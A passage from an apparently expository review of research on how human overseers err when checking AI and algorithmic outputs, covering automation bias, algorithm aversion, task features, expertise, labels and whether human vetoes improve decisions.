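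The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. The score gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill needed to find out why AI-written code is wrong. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

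Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last or whether the AI group would catch up with practice. The trial also tested how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Twelve relied on it heavily to write or debug their code, and they averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked it to explain the code it wrote, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Each pattern of use in this second group averaged at least 65%, about the same as the engineers who worked without AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn, or better programmers to begin with.

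[^2]: The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2%.

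## Which tasks and stakes produce which error

People rely on machines more for some jobs than for others, but most studies of this pattern do not measure how often people reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones. Some ask how acceptable it would be for a machine to make a decision, which measures a stated preference. Others measure how far people shift their answers towards advice, or let them choose between a human and a machine. Overseers seldom have that choice. For example, a hospital buys the software, and the radiologist has to work with its output.

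### Objective and subjective tasks

People trust algorithms more with tasks that seem to depend on measurable facts, such as giving directions, than with tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition, such as recommending a romantic partner. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, they ran online ads for financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human's ad and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human's ad and 0.5% on the algorithm's.

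A click on an ad shows which adviser someone is curious about, not whether they would follow the advice. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each ad, so the audiences may have differed. Another of the experiments avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only its description. Participants predicted a stock index. Some read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. On Castelo and colleagues' measure of reliance on the algorithm, the first group scored 0.41 and the second 0.22.[^3] Similarly, Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports that more people clicked on an ad for algorithmic dating advice when it presented dating as a problem that benefits from numbers.

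Shoppers seem to make a similar distinction. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (American Marketing Association, 2020) describes research with over 3,000 participants, whose choice between a human and an AI recommender depended on whether they cared more about a product's practical or sensory qualities.

The dating results also show how much the measure matters. Logg and colleagues' participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's when they predicted how much one stranger would like another. They already had the advice and were estimating a number about other people, while the people who saw the ads were deciding whom to consult about their own love lives. Someone might avoid an algorithm when making that choice but still follow one in the estimation task, which is closer to an overseer's situation.

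In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) models why subjectivity might matter. In the model, people judge an answer's quality by combining how good it looks with how good they expect answers from that source to be. The harder it is to tell a good answer from a bad one, the more they rely on the expectation. They may also simply dislike using machines, in which case they demand higher quality before accepting a machine's answer.

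Suppose a reader expects a human's answer to deserve 6 out of 10 and a machine's to deserve 4, and accepts any answer they score 5 or higher. On an objective question, 90% of the score comes from the answer itself and the rest from the reader's expectation. An answer that looks like a 7 then scores 6.9 if it comes from a human and 6.7 if it comes from a machine, so the reader accepts both. On a subjective question, where only 30% of the score comes from the answer itself, the same answer scores 6.3 if it comes from a human and 4.9 if it comes from a machine, so the reader rejects the machine's.

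If the reader instead expected the machine's answers to deserve 6, subjectivity would cause the opposite error. A machine answer that looked like a 3 would score 5.1 on the subjective question, and the reader would accept it. In this model, subjectivity strengthens the effect of whatever the overseer already believes about the machine, so it can lead to either error.

Antoniou tested the model by asking people whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some questions were objective and others subjective, and participants read that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to economists. Judging whether an answer is correct is much closer to an overseer's job than clicking on an ad is. Castelo and colleagues published their results three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the null result may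 mean that people now expect as much of chatbots as of economists. The result does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one in fields where people expect less of machines.

### Patients who feel unique

Some patients resist medical AI because they believe it would treat them like everyone else. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this concern *uniqueness neglect* in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In real and hypothetical choices, people were less likely to use a health service if a machine provided it, and they were willing to pay less for it. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual, and it disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised.

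In three of the experiments, participants rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. The first provider was always human. The second was a human or an AI, and was equally accurate, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. Participants favoured a more accurate second provider less strongly when it was an AI, and Longoni and colleagues concluded that participants resisted AI even when it performed better.

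Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) disagreed in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointing out that people still preferred the AI whenever it was more accurate. For skin cancer screening, the average rating was 4.64 when the AI was slightly better and 5.97 when it was much better. Across the three experiments, accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the second provider was human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020) that they had meant resistance with all else equal, which people weigh against other considerations. On that reading, the two sides largely agree that patients count automation against a provider but that a big enough advantage in accuracy outweighs it.

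Patients made these choices, and the effect may not carry over to overseers. Longoni and colleagues found that concern about uniqueness no longer produced resistance when people chose care for somebody else, or when the AI supported a human provider's decision instead of replacing it. A doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis is in both situations. The doctor may still think, perhaps rightly, that a recommendation overlooks something about the patient, but these experiments give little reason to expect doctors to wrongly override the AI because of a general feeling that machines ignore what is unique.

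### Moral decisions

Many people object to machines making life-and-death decisions even when the outcome is good. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked online participants how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make such decisions. Each row of the table comes from a separate study of about 240 people, and the ratings run from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

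| Decision | Outcome | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike on a terrorist | The strike misses and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

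When describing the failed surgery and the missile strike, Bigman and Gray told participants that the machine had no compassion and that the human had plenty. This could have widened the gap, but the gap was almost as large when they repeated the missile study without those words (2.77 and 1.65).

Bigman and Gray attribute the gap to a belief that moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Participants who thought the decision-maker was less able to do either tended to find its decisions less acceptable, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap. But a correlation between answers on the same questionnaire is weak evidence of a cause. When the machine had an expressive voice and described its emotions, participants rated it as more able to feel but did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine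 may also have seemed uncanny, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

People were much more willing to accept a machine when they could compare it directly with a doctor. When participants chose which of the two should decide about the surgery, 7% picked the machine if both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did if the machine's rate was 95%. Other participants rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. They found a machine with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with 75%. People's objection to a machine can therefore seem much firmer when they rate it alone than when they choose between two options.

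These studies all measured stated preferences or hypothetical choices about who should decide, and they mostly concerned machines acting alone. Given a third option, 64 of 100 people wanted a doctor who received the machine's recommendation, 32 wanted a doctor alone and 4 wanted the machine alone. Most people objected only to the machine having the final say. Automation bias can occur when a doctor receives a machine's recommendation, but nobody in these studies had to judge whether a recommendation was right. A judge who believes that a computer should never decide parole might discount its advice, or might follow it more comfortably because the judge formally makes the final decision.

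### When preference turns towards the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they prefer the human. Detecting fraud in millions of transactions meets both conditions. In medical diagnosis, people may accept that the AI is more accurate but still want someone who will consider their circumstances.

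To test this, Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. If ratings follow bell curves with equal spread, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. So the average preference reverses, but many people in each group go against the trend.

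A second meta-analysis shows why a single average is not very informative. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of consumer experiments and found an average resistance to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

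Qin and colleagues compared results across studies, and tasks that call for personal treatment also tend to be more emotional and have higher stakes. Their data include both attitudes and behaviour, but the outcome is whether people prefer AI or humans, not whether they can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Still, the result suggests that overseers might be most willing to accept wrong outputs in large, impersonal jobs that machines are known to do well, and most willing to override right ones where each case seems special.

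### Grave consequences

People are less willing to use an algorithm when more is at stake. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm that was more likely to succeed. The researchers described a serious decision, such as evaluating an MRI scan, to some participants and a trivial one, such as selecting recipes, to others. Participants turned down the algorithm more often when the described consequences were more serious. If people behave this way in real life, they give up accuracy in the decisions where it matters most. Castelo and colleagues also report that people relied on algorithms more for less consequential tasks.

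However, no patient's treatment depended on the answer in this experiment. The scan and recipe tasks also differ in more than their consequences, since people may be used to software that suggests recipes and may expect a diagnosis to need more personal attention. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the consequences of a mistake.

Even solid evidence that people avoid algorithms for grave decisions would not show that they check an algorithm carefully once they have one. They do have more reason to check when errors are more serious. In the earlier example, a check was worth 1.8 minutes when an error took an hour to fix. If the error took 100 hours to fix, the same check would be worth three hours.

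But people do not reliably respond to that incentive. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode allergy alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as alerts in general. Many of these overrides may have been right, since alerts about severe reactions can also be wrong. In the flight simulations, nearly every pilot shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, although this is one of the most serious decisions a pilot can make. That experiment had no low-stakes version for comparison, and the pilots knew they were in a simulator.

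Laypeople can also trust AI too much on health, even though they say they are wary of machines in that field. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes an experiment by Shekar and colleagues in which people without medical training read answers to medical questions. They gave AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about the same ratings as doctors' answers, and said they would probably follow the inaccurate advice. The doctors' answers may not have been their best work, and the participants only stated what they would do. But a general reluctance to take advice from machines will not protect people who cannot recognise bad advice, especially if they don't know a machine wrote it.

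Higher stakes could lower an overseer's override threshold, or improve their sensitivity by making them check each case more carefully. Experiments on which adviser people choose cannot separate these effects. Researchers would have to give people the same right and wrong outputs at different stakes, and record both error rates and the time spent checking.

### Difficult tasks

People rely more on algorithms as tasks become harder, at least when the question has a definite answer. *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, then revised their estimates after receiving advice. They gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to other people's estimates, and this preference grew as the counting became harder. They also penalised poor advice more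 heavily when it came from the algorithm.

Giving advice more weight on a hard task is often sensible. If a person and an algorithm are both right on average and make independent errors, the best weight for the algorithm's advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. When both are typically off by 10, this is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. If a harder photograph leaves the person typically off by 30 and the algorithm still off by 10, the best weight rises to 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9. But if the algorithm is also off by 30, the best weight stays at 0.5, and a person who moves more than halfway towards the advice is relying on it too much. People can feel a task getting harder for them, but they usually can't tell whether it has also become harder for the algorithm.

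A difference between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people turn away from algorithms when outcomes are harder to predict. A crowded photograph contains an exact number of people, and it is easy to imagine a computer counting them all. Nobody can know next year's sales exactly, so people who want a perfect answer may prefer to try their own judgment. Difficulty may therefore favour wrong acceptance when people think the machine can overcome it, and wrong override when they think neither a machine nor a person can.

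### Time pressure

One small experiment measured how time pressure affected professionals' errors. Twenty-eight trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue, which pathologists routinely do by eye and often disagree about. They first worked alone and later repeated the estimates with an AI's suggestions. Each round had a time limit for some of the images.

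The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but the experiment also found an automation-bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which wrong advice led an expert to change a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With 28 participants and few reversals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in the reversal rate.

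The experts also tended to follow the AI more closely when its suggestion resembled their own first estimate, a sign of *confirmation bias* (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes). Time pressure appeared to weaken this bias, perhaps because people in a hurry have less opportunity to compare the suggestion with their own view. That would also make them less able to notice a bad suggestion.

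Whether time pressure makes people wrongly accept a system's advice probably depends on whether accepting is quicker than overriding. A pathologist can save time by accepting the system's number, but for a doctor interrupted by a drug alert, dismissing the alert can be quicker, so time pressure could cause more wrong overrides in prescribing.

### The evidence by feature

| Feature of the task | Error it probably favours | Kind of evidence | Strength |
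|---|---|---|---|
| Seems subjective | Wrong override if people expect little of the machine; wrong acceptance if they expect a lot | Ad clicks, reliance on advice, and judgments of whether answers are correct | Moderate for choice of adviser; weak and mixed for errors |
| Seems to depend on a patient's unique traits | Wrong override, mainly by patients deciding for themselves | Real and hypothetical choices of provider | Moderate for patients; weak for overseers |
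| Involves a moral decision | Wrong override, if the objection to machines deciding extends to their advice | Ratings of acceptability and hypothetical choices | Strong for stated preference; none for errors |
| Machine seems more capable and the task impersonal | Wrong acceptance | Meta-analysis of preferences, both attitudes and behaviour | Strong for preference; indirect for errors |
| Has grave consequences | Refusal to use the algorithm; unclear once it is in use | Choices between described advisers, and hospital records of overridden alerts | Moderate for refusal; weak for checking |
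| Is difficult but has a definite answer | Wrong acceptance when the machine also struggles | Weight given to advice in three experiments | Moderate for reliance; indirect for errors |
| Must be done quickly | Whichever error comes from the quicker response | Right estimates that 28 experts changed after wrong advice | Weak |

[^3]: These scores are for participants who had not read about algorithms doing human-like work such as making art. Among those who had, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36.

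## How descriptions of the machine and the overseer's expertise matter

Overseers usually know something about where an output came from. The doctors who classified heart sounds had read that their AI system was 96% accurate, and many of them doubted themselves rather than the system when it began to fail. Several experiments have tested how much such descriptions matter.

### Identifying aircraft with a second opinion

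In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. Participants first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more planes, with some features partly or completely hidden.

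After most answers, participants received a second opinion and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether they described the source as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no second opinion and their first answer was final.

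Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a second opinion. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the source of that opinion was described as fully tested, but more often for the AI when the source was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to participants who distrusted AI in general.

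Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about what they had heard of AI and which applications they had used. According to their statistical model, people with the least background switched to the AI's answer 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete novices avoid AI, beginners rely on it too much, and knowledgeable people rely on it about as much as they should.

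The curve doesn't establish that, because it shows how often people switched, not how often they were wrong. The AI's advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so someone who switched more would lose more right answers but also correct more wrong ones. The fall at the far end is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model allowed the curve to bend only once.

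A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn offers better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. They looked at people who had done badly in the practice rounds, and at the times the AI's advice led them to switch from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one. The share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at telling good advice from bad, although they may also have tried harder.

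### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had taken part in the earlier study in 2022. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They coded switching to the AI's wrong answer as automation bias, and not switching to its right answer as algorithm aversion.

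By the researchers' figures, civilians showed automation bias in 9.0% of rounds and cadets in 3.9%, while both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45%. These percentages are of all rounds counted, including those in which the error in question was impossible. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of the rounds should have had wrong advice, which allows a rough correction.

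| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Coded as automation bias | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of rounds with right advice (estimate) | 90% | 89% |

The estimates for wrong advice are close to the 18.2% and 8.3% from Kahn and colleagues' own model, which used only rounds with wrong advice. The estimates still understate the rate of wrong acceptance, *o*, because they leave out rounds in which the participant and the AI made the same mistake.

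The estimates for right advice are too high to believe. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of first answers, however accurate those answers are. That would give about 780 rounds for civilians and 260 for cadets. The actual totals are twice as large and match the expected number of easier rounds with any AI advice.

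The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the participant was right and the AI agreed, so there was no reason to switch. Under the coding rule, each of these would count as algorithm aversion. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice, such rounds would make up about 200 of the 229 in the table. These counts cannot support either of Kahn and colleagues' conclusions, that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that it was equally common in both groups.

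The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, and so had good reason to reject wrong advice. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. In the larger study, people who got every practice picture right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

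Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups. However, a score out of five is a crude measure, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the influence of skill. The cadets also switched about half as often as civilians whether the advice came from an AI (6.5% of rounds versus 12.1%) or a person (6.1% versus 11.1%).[^4] Training specific to AI would not obviously make someone less likely to listen to a human analyst.

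Cadets switched more often when the researchers described their adviser as fully tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described its testing as incomplete (4.6%). The matched civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues infer that cadets base their confidence on evidence of reliability, which is sensible if such descriptions are accurate. But in the experiment, the source described as fully tested was no more likely to be right, so the description did not help cadets tell good advice from bad. A false claim of extensive testing would presumably have persuaded them just as well.

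Military personnel can also be wary of AI in particular. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real AI targeting system. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, which was greater when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage and weaker when the system explained its recommendations. Reluctance to approve a strike is a wrong override only if the recommendation was right, and it may be reasonable to want more certainty before killing bystanders. Still, these results make it hard to generalise from the West Point cadets to soldiers choosing targets.

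### Teachers and unfair marks

A label saying who made a suggestion can affect professionals even when the error is easy to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which of them were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the mark, and others that an AI system had. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four correct answers deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where one correct answer deserved a 2. Each teacher then marked the exercise.

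| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, human label | Average distance from the fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had suggested it. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), the basis for the 22% figure in their abstract. That figure refers to the size of the correction, not the share of teachers who accepted the AI's mark. In both groups, the average teacher's mark was off by about half as much as the suggested one.

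When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. A school that tested its teachers only with lenient mistakes might therefore miss a tendency to defer to harsh ones. The suggested mark was always wrong, so the experiment did not test whether teachers would override a correct mark more often if it came from an AI.

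Goulas and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the effect itself. They attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent, but teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

The extra deference to the harsh AI mark was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant in the opposite groups. These comparisons are tentative because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap. Even so, they give schools little reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be the best at checking AI.

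Descriptions can also draw attention to a machine's mistakes. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had read that an AI could make mistakes later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Some of the difference may have arisen because people who expected errors were more willing to report them.

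### People who like AI and people who doubt it

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people's general attitudes towards AI affect the way they check its work. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, each with one figure to accept or mark as wrong. The last seven figures were the same for everyone but appeared in random order, and four of them were wrong.

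The researchers randomly varied three features of the job. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, and some could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Neither the early figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. In the 2015 forecasting studies, people abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes, but they had learned the true answers. The people checking emissions had to spot the early errors for themselves, which may explain the different result. The bonus may have failed because it was small and few could win it, or because participants were already doing their best.

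Having to type in a correction did make people reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also overrode fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work therefore seems to have made people want stronger reasons before overriding a figure. The paper's abstract mentions only the increase in wrong acceptances.

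Of the participants, 1,230 had completed a survey on their attitudes towards AI at least a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. These attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably.

However, the sceptics also overrode more of the correct figures, as people with a lower threshold for overriding would. A low threshold raised accuracy in this experiment because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting all seven without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting them all would have scored 43%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same strategies would score 5% and 95%. The sceptics may also have been better at telling right figures from wrong ones, but their higher accuracy does not prove it. If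 an organisation chose sceptical reviewers for an accurate system, the extra wrong overrides might outnumber the extra errors caught.

Similarly, Choudhury and colleagues found that clinicians who had said beforehand that they would like to use AI in their practice gave its recommendations higher trust ratings. As with the crowd workers, these attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the clinicians could explain the result.

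### What experience protects against

People who do not know the subject will miss some errors, whatever they think of AI. In the emissions task, participants caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. One figure was correct, but participants had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% accepted it.

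The participants were crowd workers, so the study did not test whether specialists would do better. But it shows how ignorance of a subject can lead to both errors, since people missed the faulty figures and rejected the valid one because they lacked the same kind of knowledge. Expertise should help by improving sensitivity, as it seemed to in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

Professional experience can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions before and after seeing an AI's advice. They kept their answer about 86% of the time when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, but switched only about 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. More experienced dermatologists relied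 less on the AI.

These doctors were reluctant to change their answers, so they rarely gave up a right one but also rarely corrected a wrong one. The national security forecasters showed a similar reluctance. Experience does not always protect people this well. In the mammography experiment, it only partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both see a tumour in the same blurred X-ray, the blur may have misled them both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate tests would provide. A radiologist who overlooks this will be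 too confident when the AI agrees. Years of learning to recognise tumours in scans may not teach a radiologist how to combine two opinions about the same image.

Doctors' training also seems to help little when detecting an error requires statistical reasoning. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors judged the treatment moderately effective for patients labeled "low sensitivity", even when the results contradicted this. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors still credited it with some effect. Their answers closely resembled those of people without medical training in an earlier study. The doctors had no experience with this treatment, so they might still be better than laypeople at checking a familiar diagnosis.

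Experience helps even less when the problem is attention, because experts also miss rare targets and become complacent. Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee that people will catch its errors either, since a language model's errors misled even physicians who had taken a course on using it. An organisation that relies on senior staff to catch a machine's errors therefore needs to know whether they miss them because they can't recognise them or because they aren't paying attention.

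### Advice that fits a stereotype

Overseers may also follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe about a group of people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) calls this *selective adherence* and reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert. The first, with 605 participants, found no sign that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904, also found no difference between the two sources, but people were more likely to follow advice from either when it matched a stereotype.

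The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, showed no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to biased decisions. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of officials from before the scandal, so professional experience or another difference from the earlier participants could also explain the result.

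Selective adherence is easy to miss because it may cause opposite errors for different groups. Suppose an algorithm flags welfare claims as fraudulent or clears them, and an official finds fraud more believable in one group than in another. The official might accept false accusations against the first group and dismiss accurate ones against the second. Averaged over all claims, the official's error rates could match those of a colleague who treats both groups alike, so an auditor would have to calculate *u* and *o* separately for each group.

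[^4]: The overall switching rates are higher in the paper's summary statistics, at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. Cadets switched much less often than civilians in both sets of figures.

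## Whether a human veto improves decisions in practice

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis may do better than the doctor would alone but worse than the AI would alone. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI needs to compare doctors who have one with doctors who don't. Anyone who claims that letting doctors overrule the AI makes it safer needs to compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone.

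### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (0.07 to 0.39).

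The average hides a large difference between tasks where people were better and tasks where the AI was.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI did better than people | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text | +0.19 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person writing with an AI can supply the ideas and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision and the person chose between the two, which is much closer to a veto.

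The benchmark is demanding because Vaccaro and colleagues picked the better performer after seeing the results, while an organisation has to guess beforehand. When the two are nearly equal, luck helps decide which scores higher, which makes the benchmark slightly too high.

In one experiment in the collection, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged 55% of hotel reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Both tasks therefore left room to beat the AI, but people using it did so only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

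Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, and without eight outliers the shortfall was 0.20. People also checked only a small sample of the agents' work. Still, the earlier analysis found the same pattern, and the two have almost no papers in common.

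About seven in eight experiments on AI assistance never tested the AI alone, so they cannot show whether the person contributed anything. Leaving out that test can hide a large gap. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

Even the gain over people working alone doesn't extend to everyone. In a field experiment described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer-service agents, who could send, edit or ignore the messages it proposed. On average, these agents worked faster and got better ratings, though customers were about as likely as before to return within three days with the same problem. But for the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and more customers returned.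 These agents also spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly when they used the assistant, so it may have disrupted an effective routine rather than misled them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers know the right answer to every case in a laboratory study, but in many real jobs the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the answer. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem because outcomes are known only for cases that received one of the two decisions.

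Suppose a judge detains 100 people against an algorithm's advice. The judge was mostly right if 90 of them would have fled or committed a crime, and mostly wrong if only 10 would have, but the court's records look identical in both cases. Estimating what they would have done from the outcomes of released defendants with the same scores doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may have released those people after noticing something reassuring about them.

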